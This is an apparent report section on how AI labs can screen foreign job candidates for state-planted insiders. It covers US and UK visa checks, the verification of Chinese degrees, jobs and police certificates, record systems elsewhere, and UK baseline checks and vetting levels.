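The second Trump administration has added several visa measures, only some of which are security checks. In June 2025, the State Department began telling applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media accounts public so that officers could read them, and in December it extended the requirement to H-1B applicants. Officers may now find an affiliation that an applicant left off her form, though this is more likely with a careless applicant than with a planted one, who has had time to remove such evidence from her accounts.

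The announced revocation of Chinese students' visas is harder to assess. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would begin revoking them, including those of students with ties to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", according to TRT World's *Rubio says US will begin revoking visas for Chinese students*. He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong. About 277,000 Chinese students were in the country in the 2023/24 academic year, so even a narrow reading of "critical fields" could have affected many people. But in August 2025 Trump said he would let in 600,000 Chinese students, which is hard to reconcile with mass revocation. Rubio's statement is evidence of a threat, so a lab should not assume that officials have since re-examined every Chinese student.

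The $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions is a labour-market measure that involves no security check. Trump imposed it in September 2025 for workers coming from abroad and a year later extended it to September 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*, 2026). A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but another in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as an unauthorised tax, and an appeals court declined to suspend the Massachusetts ruling (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). On September 30, a California court also blocked the agencies from enforcing the fee.

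As of early October 2026, employers did not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), but the government intends to collect the money if a court lifts the order blocking it. A separate fee of $103,265 was still a proposal. It would affect labs more because it would also apply to first-time H-1B applicants already in the United States, such as new graduates of American universities, whom the original fee does not cover.

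A less noticed change, a limit on how long foreign students can stay before applying for an extension, may lead to more checking. Students could previously stay for as long as their course lasted. The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security rule limits F and J visa holders to four years at a time. The rule took effect on September 15, 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education* (2026). Many American doctorates take longer than four years, so students on them will have to apply for an extension partway through. Officials will then be able to check students again after they have specialised, though the rule does not guarantee that anyone will review their research.

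### Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme

Britain requires many foreign researchers to obtain a separate certificate before they work in a sensitive subject. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office issues these certificates through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The scheme is meant to stop people from taking away knowledge that could help a foreign programme build weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms.

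Who has to apply depends on nationality, subject and visa. The *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts citizens of the 27 European Union members and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Chinese, Indian and Israeli citizens are among those who need a certificate. The subjects covered include artificial intelligence, computer science and mathematics, but only for research, so a student on a taught master's course in AI doesn't need a certificate, although a student on a taught master's in physics does.

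The scheme rarely applies to private labs. Recruits need a certificate only if their employer is also licensed to sponsor foreign students, which an AI company would not normally be. The job must also involve doctoral-level research in a listed subject and fall within a listed occupation. The listed occupations include research managers and a catch-all category of "other researchers", but not software developers.

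Even a university can hire some researchers without a certificate. According to the government's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, people do not need one for a research job if they have a Global Talent visa, which is for leading figures in their fields. Those with indefinite leave to remain, the British equivalent of a green card, are also exempt. If Google DeepMind has no student licence, it could hire the candidate in London without the Foreign Office assessing her under this scheme.

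Applicants must describe their planned research and list their previous studies, jobs, publications and sources of funding. They must also explain any gaps in employment and name two referees, preferably people who have known them for more than three years, one of them from their home country. Officials check this information against academic and official records and any earlier applications. Under the guidance as it stood in November 2026, they must treat information they cannot confirm as false and refuse the application.

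This is a severe way to handle an unverifiable history, because an honest applicant could fail simply because her old employer ignores enquiries. But the Foreign Office rejected only about 3 percent of applications in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026). Officials may be able to confirm most people's histories, they may not have applied such a rule strictly, or the wording may be newer than the figure.

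Applications rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, the minister Seema Malhotra told MPs in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026). The Foreign Office gave Times Higher Education a figure of nearly 40,000 a year. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) gives a count of 33,945 by November 13, 2025. The minister's total is probably a little low, because it leaves only about 1,000 applications for the last seven weeks of the year, and the average until then was about 750 a week.

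The Foreign Office aims to decide within 30 working days and says it does so in 98 percent of cases. The written answer is consistent with this, since 670 of the 33,945 applications took longer. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP for St Andrews, described delays of up to six months and said that a tenth of the university's ATAS students had their start dates affected. She also complained that even Home Office visa staff could not find out how a case was progressing.

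Officials tell the applicant and the university the outcome. A refused applicant may apply to another university straight away, or reapply for the same post after 90 days.

### What a visa check can find

Visa officials are good at recognising what their government already knows. If an intelligence service has a file on the candidate, or knows that her old employer designs missiles, a referral may reveal this, whereas a lab's reference call could not. If the government knows nothing about the candidate or her old employer, she is likely to pass.

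A visa applicant's past funder can look harmless until a security service exposes its ties to foreign intelligence. On September 30, 2026, MI5, the British security service, announced that the China General Technology Research Institute, which funds academic work on AI, cybersecurity and other subjects, has very strong ties to China's main civilian intelligence agency. More than 100 academics affiliated with British institutions had contributed to projects it funded, according to Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), and some may not have known where the money came from. An official without MI5's information would have had no reason to stop an applicant who truthfully listed the institute as a past funder, and a university or lab could not have known about the ties either.

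Checks on institutions have a different weakness because they apply to everyone who attended. The Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, compared public information about researchers in seven sensitive subjects with an Australian database of Chinese universities that have military links. It found hundreds of scientists at British universities whose ties to such institutions would have barred them from almost all postgraduate study in the United States. The society did not accuse them of any wrongdoing. Britain may have examined each of them and found nothing to object to, or it may have missed something. The data do not show which is true, or how many spies an American-style ban would have stopped.

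The same eight years in China can lead to quite different treatment, depending on a person's papers:

| The person | US technology-transfer referral | Proclamation 10043 | ATAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen applying for a doctorate in AI | Possible | Applies if the old university or employer supports military-civil fusion | Required |
| Chinese citizen joining a private lab on a work visa | Possible | Does not apply | Normally not required |
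| Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the country where she works | No visa needed | Does not apply | Not required |
| American-born citizen | No visa needed | Does not apply | Exempt |

Visa screening is also limited by its timing. Linwei Ding came to the United States twelve years before his first theft, and neither Abdulrahman Alfozan nor Ahmad Abouammo needed a visa to take his job. Officials can look for changes when someone applies for a new visa, and can revoke a visa if they learn something new, but both depend on information reaching the government. A lab may well learn before the government does that an employee has started a company in Beijing.

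Neither government seems to have published a study of how many would-be thieves its visa checks stop. Britain will not release figures on how many ATAS applications from Chinese citizens it approves and refuses, citing national security in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. This is understandable, since a hostile intelligence service could use such figures to choose its next applicant, but without them a lab cannot tell how much reassurance to take from a visa.

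A visa could be weak or strong evidence that a candidate is not a plant, depending on how many plants officials stop. Suppose, with all figures assumed, that 10 of 10,000 visa applicants are plants, and that officials refuse 3 percent of the honest applicants and 30 percent of the plants. Seven plants and about 9,690 honest people then receive visas. The share of plants falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400, so the visa should barely change the lab's opinion of a candidate. If officials instead stopped nine of the ten plants, the share would fall to about 1 in 9,700, and the visa would be among the strongest evidence the lab had. The plants who got through would also tend to be the best prepared, with the fewest known associations for the lab's own checks to find.

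## Verifying records from China and other closed systems

Only the candidate can request most of the Chinese records that could confirm her past, so the lab has to ask her for them and then verify that they are genuine. This works well for degrees and passably for jobs, but for criminal convictions, the certificate she can get contains much less information than its name suggests.

### Identity

Chinese police issue the national identity card and keep the household register, or *hukou*, which records where each citizen officially lives. A foreign employer cannot search the register, but it can see the candidate's passport and ask for a notarised birth certificate. The US consulate in Guangzhou requires this certificate from immigrant-visa applicants born in mainland China, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Consulate General Guangzhou, China*.

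Records are often hard to match to the right person because many different Chinese names look the same in Latin letters. A search for "Wei Zhang", for example, returns work by many different people. The lab should ask for the candidate's name in Chinese characters and her date of birth, and check that both match across her passport, degree report and job records.

Iran's main identity document is a booklet called the *shenasnameh*, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Visa* page on Iran. Older versions have handwritten details and an attached photograph, while newer ones have watermarks and a printed photograph. Registry officials also record name changes and corrections to the date of birth in the booklet, so a lab that sees every page may learn why an old diploma has a different name.

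Comparing a new hire's passport with the person who arrives on the first day will catch some impostors, but not someone whose government issued a real passport in an invented name. Fingerprints taken for a US visa link that person's later applications to the first one, but they cannot show that the name on the first application was true.

### Degrees

Chinese universities report their graduates to provincial authorities, which pass the records to a Ministry of Education platform. By June 2020 the platform held more than 200 million certificates issued since 1991, according to *A Road of Development* (2023), a presentation published by TAICEP, an association of credential evaluators. The public can access these records through the China Higher Education Student Information website (CHSI). A sample CHSI report describes the site as the only one the ministry has designated for authenticating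 qualifications.

The candidate registers under her real name, finds her own record and applies for a verification report, which carries a code. She sends the report to the lab, which enters the code on the CHSI site and compares the result with the document. The lab should type in the site's address itself, since a forged report could link to a fake site. CHSI likewise tells users to scan its codes only with its own mini program. The reports also have anti-forgery shading, but China Daily's *Anti-counterfeiting measures adopted by online verification report* (2018) ranks the online check as the most effective protection.

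The lab can't look up a report without the code from the candidate, so the procedure requires her consent. CHSI also forbids using a report for other purposes without its owner's agreement, so the lab should tell her why it wants the report. Reports last six months, according to Tsinghua University's *Graduation Degree Verification Guide*, and she can extend them. If the report expires before the lab checks it, the lab will have to ask her to extend it.

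How quickly the lab can verify a certificate depends on the year of graduation. The online report covers certificates conferred in or after 2001, according to China Daily. If a certificate is older or missing from the database, the graduate must apply for a different verification report, which covers all years. In 2018, 35 agencies prepared these reports using the same platform and procedure (China Daily, *Brief introduction to verification report*, 2018). A senior researcher who graduated in 1998 may therefore need longer to prove that he graduated than a colleague who graduated in 2018, and the lab cannot infer anything about him from the delay.

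Chinese graduates normally receive two documents, and the lab should verify both. The qualification certificate shows that a student completed the course. The degree certificate shows that the university awarded a degree, which some students who complete the course do not receive. A separate degree centre, the CDGDC, used to issue reports on degree certificates, and its name still appears on some candidates' papers. *The CDGDC degree verification report of my degree certificate is in Chinese*, from the American credential evaluator WES, now directs graduates who need a translated degree report to the ministry's Center for Student Services and Development (CSSD), and through it to CHSI. *Examples from online verification portals*, from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, shows CSSD reports on both kinds of certificate as model proof for employers to follow.

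A CHSI report is good evidence that a degree is real, but it does not prove that the person named on it attended the university, since Chinese officials have uncovered people who studied under someone else's name. It also leaves out most of what a security officer would want to know, such as which research group the candidate joined and who paid for its work.

### Jobs

China has no employment register that a foreign company can search, but a candidate can get two official records that partly serve the same purpose. Chinese employers have to pay social-insurance contributions for their staff, and the candidate can download a statement of hers, often from the local government's website. The national tax app shows the income that employers have reported for her. Both records can show when she was paid and usually who paid her.

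The contributions may name a staffing agency instead of the company she worked for, since many Chinese firms hire through agencies. Some people who need an unbroken record to help them buy a home or settle in a large city pay a small firm to make contributions for them, though they never work there. Interns and students may have no contributions at all. The lab should either ask her to open the records live on a video call or check the code on a downloaded statement, since anyone can edit a PDF.

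A candidate who has worked in China may have a leaving certificate, which Chinese labour law requires an employer to issue when a contract ends. It typically states her employment dates and position, and it is easy to forge. The lab can ask the company's personnel department to confirm it, using a telephone number the lab has found independently. Some departments will confirm only the dates, and others won't reply to a stranger abroad. If she still works there, she could lose her job because of the call.

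China also keeps a personnel file, the *dang'an*, that follows most graduates from university through their careers. Neither the graduate nor a foreign employer can normally read it. The Chinese authorities could therefore know far more than the lab about her eight years in China, even if she hides nothing.

### The police certificate

China's national rules on criminal-record searches, the Ministry of Public Security's *公安机关办理犯罪记录查询工作规定*, took effect on 31 December 2021. Anyone may ask the police for their own record or authorise another adult to ask. An employer may ask about its staff and recruits only for jobs that a Chinese law or regulation closes to people with certain convictions, such as lawyer or schoolteacher. The employer's application must cite the relevant provision.

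When an American lab hires for a job in California, the candidate has to apply for the Chinese criminal record check. The lab can't request it because it has no Chinese law to cite that bars people with criminal records from the job, and no address in China whose police station would handle the request. L&E Global's *China* (2022), a summary from an alliance of employment law firms, could mislead American readers on this point with its heading, "Employers are Empowered to Check the Criminal Records of certain Employees and Candidates".

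If the police find no record, they issue a certificate of no criminal record, normally within three working days. If they find one, they issue a notice refusing to provide the certificate. The applicant can dispute the result, and the police have 15 working days to answer, or longer in a complicated case.

Only a final court judgment of guilt counts as a criminal record. People get a clean certificate if the police detained them without a conviction following, if prosecutors investigated but decided not to charge them, or if they are still awaiting trial. The police must also certify that a person has no record if their only offence was committed before the age of 18 and led to a sentence of five years or less. These exclusions are reasonable protections, and most countries have similar ones. The certificate covers only what officials have entered in the ministry's database by the day of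 the search.

Chinese courts convict people for political speech, so a lab that rejected everyone without a clean criminal record certificate could turn away a dissident, who has more reason than most to keep secrets from Beijing. The certificate also would not show work for Chinese intelligence, because that is not a crime in China.

A candidate already living abroad signs a power of attorney and sends it to a relative or lawyer in China, who applies for a police certificate from the police where her household is registered. That person then takes the certificate to a notary, who produces a booklet with a translation for use abroad. According to Chodorow Law Offices' *Sample China Police Certificate for Submission to U.S. Immigration Authorities*, the booklet does not include the police certificate on which the notary relied. The lab should ask for copies of both.

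China has joined the Apostille Convention, under which a single official stamp shows other member countries that the signature and seal on a document are authentic, but not that its contents are true.

The UK Home Office's country guidance, *Countries A to F*, describes stricter rules. Its entry for China says that individuals must apply in person, not by post or through an embassy, and that representatives should ask the local police for instructions. That entry dates from August 2016, so the 2021 rules on proxies supersede it. The guidance also warns that procedures vary between cities, which may still be true.

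The American-born citizen who spent the same eight years in China can also get a certificate. The Beijing Municipal Government accepts applications, in person or through a proxy, from foreigners who have lived in the country for at least 180 days in total. A candidate born Chinese who has since naturalised elsewhere no longer has a household registration, and may first have to find out which office will take her request.

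### What investigators will still do in China

All these checks use official channels and the candidate's cooperation. A private investigator might once have gone further and spoken discreetly to neighbours, former colleagues or people who knew the company, but Chinese law made this risky even then. In 2014 a Shanghai court jailed the British investigator Peter Humphrey and his American wife, Yu Yingzeng, for illegally obtaining personal information.

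China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies even to ordinary background checks. An investigator in China needs a legal basis for collecting the candidate's data, usually her consent. If consent is the basis, she must consent separately to sending the data to a lab abroad, after being told who will receive it and why. Financial records and some other sensitive data also require separate consent. She cannot consent for her parents or her former manager, so it is harder to ask about them lawfully.

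In March 2024, regulators dropped the requirement to file a standard contract or pass a security review for most companies that send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year out of China. A lab's screening firm would probably fall under that limit, though it would still need a lawful basis for collecting the data.

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023, is more worrying for investigators. The earlier law concentrated on state secrets and intelligence, and the revision added other documents, data and materials related to national security and national interests, without defining them. The law is unlikely to cover questions about where the candidate went to university, but it might cover asking whether her old employer builds missile guidance systems, which is one of the things the lab most wants to know.

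The best-known police action came in March 2023, before the revision. The authorities closed the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm that investigates companies and people, and detained five employees, all Chinese nationals. Mintz said it operated lawfully and had received no official notice of a case (Hong Kong Free Press, *US due diligence firm Mintz Group says 5 Chinese staff in Beijing*, 2023). The foreign ministry later referred to suspected "illegal operations" but gave no details (TRT World, *China releases five detained staff from US due diligence firm Mintz Group*, 2025). After the Mintz closure, the authorities raided Capvision, which puts clients in touch with industry experts, and the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain.

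The Mintz case is weak evidence that routine hiring checks lead to arrest, because the firm's work was reportedly far more sensitive than confirming an engineer's dates of employment. In an article that The Standard also ran as *China releases Mintz employees after two year detention company says*, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said the firm had looked into possible forced labour in supply chains linked to Xinjiang. But without a public explanation of the charges, a cautious investigator cannot tell which inquiries risk arrest.

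China released all five Mintz employees in March 2025, two years after the raid. Fortune's *China frees Mintz employees as it woops top global companies* (2025) read this as an attempt to win back foreign firms while overseas investment was falling. Mintz has closed all its offices in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Saudi Gazette's *China frees staff of US consultancy firm after two years* (2025). The revised espionage law remains in force, and the U.S. State Department's *China* (2026) advisory still tells travellers to exercise increased caution because of arbitrary enforcement of local laws, exit bans and the risk of wrongful detention.

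In 2026 a lab can probably still buy a check, with the candidate's consent, of degrees, job dates and public company records. It should not expect anyone in China to make discreet enquiries about her loyalties or her employer's military work, and it should not ask, because the screening firm's Chinese staff are the people most likely to suffer for it. The lab should also ask the firm to list what it searched and whom it called, because "nothing adverse found" may mean only that everyone was too afraid to look.

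### Iran, Russia, India and elsewhere

The Home Office guidance shows how much access to criminal records varies. Its country pages are marked as updated in January 2025, but many entries are much older. The Iran entry in *Countries G to P*, dated October 2015, says the UK knows of no process for getting a certificate. But according to *Police Check For Non-Iranians*, from the Iranian Embassy in Australia, foreigners who have lived legally in Iran for at least 12 months can get one. The State Department reports that Iranians can get theirs in Iran or from an embassy.

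Iranian police certificates can be obtained, but they are harder to trust. The State Department calls the country's police records "available but unreliable" and does not require them even from people immigrating permanently, because American consulates cannot verify them. Certificates also look different depending on which office issued them, so an unusual appearance is not a sign of forgery. Iranian military service cards may be more useful for building a timeline because they give the dates of service, but the lab would have just as much trouble authenticating them.

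Russia issues non-conviction certificates through its consulates. Applicants in the United States must request them in person, according to the Russian Embassy in the USA's *Non-conviction certificate*. *Returning residents*, a page of US embassy instructions archived in 2013, required Russian certificates either to name every place where the applicant had lived for more than six months since turning 16, including university towns, or to show that officials had searched the interior ministry's central database. Those instructions may have changed, but a lab can still ask whether a certificate is based on a list of residences or a search of the central database, which affects what it covers.

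India is far more open, but its system is local. Applicants usually go to the police where they live or to a regional passport office, and fees vary by state. A British employer may submit the form for a candidate who consents in writing. If a candidate has lived in Delhi, Bangalore and Ahmedabad, the lab has to ask which cities' police records the search covered. Bolivia explicitly separates local searches, which it offers within 24 hours, from national ones, which take three to seven days.

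War can leave a country without records or without anyone to search them. The Home Office knows of no process for obtaining records from Iraq or Libya. Its entry for Afghanistan, dated March 2017, describes applying through the Afghan embassy in London, but the Taliban have since taken power and the embassy closed in September 2024.

| Place | Who can apply | Main weakness for a lab |
|---|---|---|
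| China | The person or a proxy; employers only where a legal job ban applies | Shows only final convictions in the database |
| Iran | The person, in Iran or through an embassy | Outsiders cannot verify it |
| Russia | The person, at a consulate | May not cover every place of residence |
| India | The person; employers with consent | Local police may search only local files |
| Hong Kong | The person, for visas and adoptions | Not normally available for a job |
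| South Korea | The person, for immigration | Not valid for a job application |

As the last two rows show, friendly governments can also have difficult record systems. South Korea is an American ally, but its police certificate is no more useful to a private employer than Hong Kong's. If a lab treated a missing certificate as suspicious, it would have to suspect a candidate from Seoul before one from Shanghai.

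The lab should not assume that a visa officer has seen a candidate's police records. The United States requires them from immigrant visa applicants but not routinely from temporary workers, according to the general instructions in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Visa* pages. The UK requires them from skilled workers entering certain jobs in health, education and social care, but not AI research. A domestic criminal-record check seldom helps. Northern Ireland's official service, for example, cannot normally see foreign records from outside 15 EU countries, according to *AccessNI checks for overseas applicants*.

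In British aviation, staff who need a criminal-record check must supply a certificate from each country where they lived continuously for six months or more in the past five years. If that is impossible, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Overseas criminal record checks* allows a sworn statement and a character reference instead, along with evidence of why no certificate is available. A sworn statement is weak evidence, since a spy would be willing to lie in one. But it records that the candidate tried to get a certificate, and it gives the employer grounds for dismissal if she turns out to have lied.

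### Other evidence of where a researcher was

AI researchers leave more public traces than most applicants. The weight a trace deserves depends on who created it, when, and whether the candidate could have changed it since.

Records from countries where the candidate lived later are usually the strongest. A university in Singapore or Canada will often confirm a former employee's dates, and its officials have no reason to help a Chinese agency build a false history. These records contain little about the years before she arrived, but they can expose an inconsistency, for instance if the CV she gave the university lists a different employer for 2022 than her current CV does.

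Former colleagues are the next source to consult, provided the lab finds them itself. It might pick a co-author from an old paper, look up a current work address and ask about something specific, such as who ran the experiments and why the team dropped one method. A candidate would find it much harder to coach someone the lab chose than to coach a friend. Former colleagues who now live outside China can also talk more freely. They can describe the candidate's work, though they may know nothing about her life outside it.

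Papers are good evidence that a candidate did research but only fair evidence of where she did it, because authors supply their own affiliations. The journal or preprint server records the submission date, which she cannot alter. Some papers list people who contributed little, so questioning her about the paper in a technical interview is a useful test of whether she did the work. Conference programmes add a date, and a recorded talk shows her face, but many conferences between 2020 and 2022 took place online, so a talk at a Vancouver conference in those years does not prove that she went there.

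A candidate's thesis names her supervisor and often a funder, which helps screeners research her affiliations. Chinese theses have been harder to read from abroad since April 2023, when CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended much of its foreign access to dissertations. CNKI doesn't carry theses on classified subjects, and few universities publish undergraduate theses.

The dates in a code history are unreliable. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, takes the date of each change from the author's computer, so a programmer can invent years of activity in an afternoon. Discussions with other contributors on a public hosting site are much better evidence, because the site dates them and other people remember them, but such discussions will rarely exist for work inside a Chinese company because that work is rarely public.

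### One candidate's timeline

Suppose the candidate studied from September 2016 to June 2020, worked at the Chinese technology company until June 2024, then moved to a research post at a university in Singapore and applied to the American lab in late 2026.

The lab can mark each year in one of three ways. *Verified* means that an institution holding the record has confirmed it. *Corroborated* means that other evidence fits her account without proving it. *Unverifiable* means that the lab has only her word, or documents it cannot test. In the last column, the lab marks each year again, leaving out any record that the Chinese state or a Chinese company could have supplied.

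| Year | Evidence | Mark | Without Chinese official or company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHSI report shows enrolment | Verified | Unverifiable |
| 2017 | CHSI report | Verified | Unverifiable |
| 2018 | CHSI report; contributions to a public software project run from Germany | Verified | Corroborated |
| 2019 | CHSI report; workshop paper with a foreign co-author | Verified | Corroborated |
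| 2020 | CHSI report to June; social-insurance record from July | Verified, then corroborated | Unverifiable |
| 2021 | Social-insurance record; conference paper with two colleagues | Corroborated | Corroborated |
| 2022 | Contributions from a staffing agency that does not name the client; no publications | Unverifiable | Unverifiable |
| 2023 | Social-insurance record; a former colleague, now in Canada, describes her work | Corroborated | Corroborated |
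| 2024 | Social-insurance record to June; Singapore university from August | Corroborated, then verified | Unverifiable, then verified |
| 2025 | Singapore university | Verified | Verified |
| 2026 | Singapore university | Verified | Verified |

The eight years in China now look much less blank. A lab worried about an inflated CV could stop after the third column and ask her about 2022. She might say she worked on an internal advertising system, and a colleague from that team might confirm it. If nobody can confirm it, the year stays unverifiable, which is common for engineers who build products and don't publish.

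A "verified" mark for 2017 means only that she was enrolled that year. It doesn't rule out a part-time job in a military laboratory. The lab screening her should record what each mark covers so that later readers don't assume it covers more.

In the last column, none of the Chinese years remains verified, and all of 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2022 becomes unverifiable. The eight years were unverifiable from the start in the sense that the records are independent of her but not of the state that the lab is worried about.

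### Genuine papers

A government that places an agent can give her a real passport, enter a real degree in the national database and have a company pay real contributions. The lab's checks would then find nothing wrong, because the records would be genuine.

Suppose, with all figures assumed, that 1,000 people apply to a lab. Fifty have invented a degree or a job, and one is a planted insider with genuine records. If the lab's checks catch 90 percent of the fabricators and wrongly reject nobody, they remove 45 dishonest applicants, which easily justifies the cost. But the planted insider remains, and her share of the pool rises slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 955.

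The checks can still be useful against a state. Some operations are low-budget and careless, and people applying under false identities may have no real history to support the documents they send. A better cover story still has to agree with sources that the state does not control, such as a foreign co-author's memory or an old conference programme. This is a reason to put more effort into those sources than into collecting more stamps on a police certificate.

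But the agency could avoid the problem by approaching an established researcher. Her degree, job and papers would be genuine, and her former colleagues would describe her accurately. The lab could verify every year of her timeline without finding anything false.

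## The UK's baseline check and Trusted Research guidance

A lab has to decide how far back to check a candidate's history and what to do about periods it can't confirm. The British government sets rules on both for its own workforce in the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The current version, 7.0 (UK Government, 2024), covers civil servants, the armed forces, temporary staff, contractors and suppliers. If a lab sold its services to a ministry, its staff who handled government information would have to pass through these checks.

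The lab is not required to apply the standard to its other staff, but it can copy it. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organisations on security, describes much the same checks in a guide for companies that run essential services. NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023) encourages other businesses to use the guide as they see fit.

### The four checks

An employer starts the checks after the candidate accepts a provisional offer and makes the offer formal only once she has passed. An employer following the standard may not use the checks to sift applicants, so it can't leave someone off a shortlist because her records will take longer to obtain.

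The employer confirms the candidate's name, date of birth and address, and compares her with the photograph on an official document. The UK Government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard BPSS Policy* (2024) accepts any valid passport, but accepts driving licences only from the UK, the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands. Bank statements and utility bills count as proof of address if they are less than six months old. A candidate who has just arrived in the UK may have neither. The employer can then ask for a signed photograph and a statement from a professional, or another person of good standing, who has known her for at least two years. That person can live outside Britain, so a former supervisor in Singapore could qualify.

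The second check confirms the right to work, and every British employer must carry it out by law. An employer can look up a foreign national's immigration status on a Home Office website.

The employer must also verify at least the past three years of employment or study. It can ask former employers or use British tax records, and may accept a PDF of those records from the candidate. A lab should give that PDF less weight than a reply from a former employer.

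The standard recommends but does not require that employers obtain references or other evidence for gaps that add up to six months or more. BS 7858, the British Standard that many private companies follow when they screen staff, is stricter. According to NPSA, it allows no unverified gap longer than 31 days.

The last check covers unspent convictions. Under British law, a conviction becomes "spent" if the offender stays free of further convictions for a set period, and most employers must then disregard it. The candidate's basic certificate comes from the Disclosure and Barring Service in England and Wales, or from its counterparts in Scotland and Northern Ireland. A conviction does not automatically disqualify the candidate. The employer considers the offence's seriousness, age and relevance to the job.

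Someone who passes can access information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification, and in exceptional cases SECRET material under supervision. Regular access to SECRET material requires national security vetting. If a lab considers its model weights as sensitive as SECRET material, these four checks are not enough, by the government's standard, for people who can copy the weights.

A pass also has no expiry date. The employer must recheck someone only in a few situations, such as when they change organisation, return after more than a year away or report a change in circumstances. This rule suits a pre-employment check, but it would not have helped Google with Linwei Ding, whose thefts began three years after he was hired.

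### Time abroad and missing records

If a candidate has lived abroad for six months or more in the past three years, a separate rule requires the employer to ask for at least one original document, such as proof of residence, a reference from an overseas employer or university, or a police certificate where one is available. On a literal reading, a single letter from a landlord in Shanghai would be enough, although the employer would still have to verify any job the candidate held there.

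NPSA suggests further evidence, including bank statements, travel itineraries and character references that state when and where the referee met the applicant. It also advises employers to verify each reference independently.

The standard recommends confirming dates through embassies where appropriate. A lab worried about the Chinese government should hesitate to do this, because asking the Chinese embassy would reveal that the candidate was about to join the lab.

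The standard's rules on police certificates leave room for judgement about how much evidence is enough. If a British criminal-record check provides too little evidence because the person lived elsewhere, the employer "shall" obtain an overseas police check. But if a department cannot get a British certificate because the person has not lived in the UK, it should find "alternative means of assurance" that match the risk it is willing to take.

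If the employer cannot complete the checks, it can reject the candidate or hire her and manage the risk. The standard gives limited UK residence as an example of when hiring may be right. The web page that carries the standard, the Cabinet Office's *Government baseline personnel security standard* (2014), adds that the employer must record the details for audit. This approach is far more forgiving than the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, under which officials treat information as false if they cannot confirm it.

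British guidance is less consistent about whether a missing record should count against an applicant. The standard lists unexplained gaps and "unresponsive references" among the possible reasons for concern, alongside forged documents and illegal activity. But NPSA says that a failure to complete overseas checks should not reflect on the applicant's honesty or integrity. A lab should prefer NPSA's approach, since a Chinese personnel department's failure to reply is hardly evidence about the candidate.

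NPSA says that while the employer waits for answers, it can check her identity and right to work, give her temporary and managed access, and make full employment conditional on the remaining checks. If those checks cannot be completed, it can still employ her with security measures that account for what it does not know about her.

### Why vetting shuts out recent arrivals

National security vetting, the British equivalent of a background investigation, ends in a decision on a security clearance. The department responsible for a post decides whether it needs vetting, according to the UK Government's *National security vetting*. A private British lab therefore cannot order vetting for its own commercial projects, just as an American lab cannot order a background investigation.

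Vetting adds information that employers cannot buy. Officials search MI5's records and see both spent and unspent convictions. They also ask about matters that the baseline check leaves out. *Vetting explained*, published by UKSV, the Cabinet Office unit that carries out vetting, lists overseas connections, family and friends who strongly influence the applicant, and private matters that someone could use against her. UKSV says it pays particular attention to countries with which Britain has "more challenging relationships".

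The three main levels differ in how much they require of applicants and in how long applicants should normally have lived in Britain. The residence periods below come from the Home Office's *Interviews and clearance*. The last column is for a researcher who moves to London in January 2027 and stays.

| Level | Main purpose | What it adds | Usual UK residence | Date she would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
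| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts near people, places or information at risk from terrorists | Security questionnaire, MI5 records, spent convictions | 3 years | January 2030 |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material | Credit history | 5 years | January 2032 |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, interviews with her and her referees | 10 years | January 2037 |

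The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) explains that people need to have lived in Britain long enough for the checks to be meaningful. A London credit agency has no file on someone who arrived last month, and British police have no record of her earlier life in Wuhan. Officials can consider other available information, so a short stay doesn't automatically rule someone out, but this information is hardest to get for people with the least history in Britain.

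Residence is a different test from nationality. A British citizen who returned to the UK after ten years in Shanghai could fail a residence requirement that a Chinese citizen who had spent those years in Manchester would meet.

The periods also vary within government. According to the *Careers* page of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, CTC and SC usually require two or more years of recent residence. AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, and some of its roles need no vetting. It has evidently found a way to employ recent arrivals even though its work is sensitive and it has access to several frontier models before their release. Its unvetted staff may not be able to use those models.

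Developed Vetting can take more than six months, while the baseline check can take weeks or less, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Under the Cabinet Office's 2018 policy, existing employees who lose a clearance receive reasons where possible, and there is a route of appeal. A lab that invents stricter checks would have to create its own appeal route.

### Matching the checks to the job

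NPSA advises employers to vary the checks with the risks of the post. Its guide sets out three levels:

| Level | Checks |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Identity, residence, right to work, and a criminal-record form that the applicant fills in |
| Medium | The above, plus a basic criminal-record certificate, qualifications, a reference from the latest employer and a search of media coverage |
| High | The above, plus dates and reasons for leaving from employers, line managers' references if possible, and financial enquiries |

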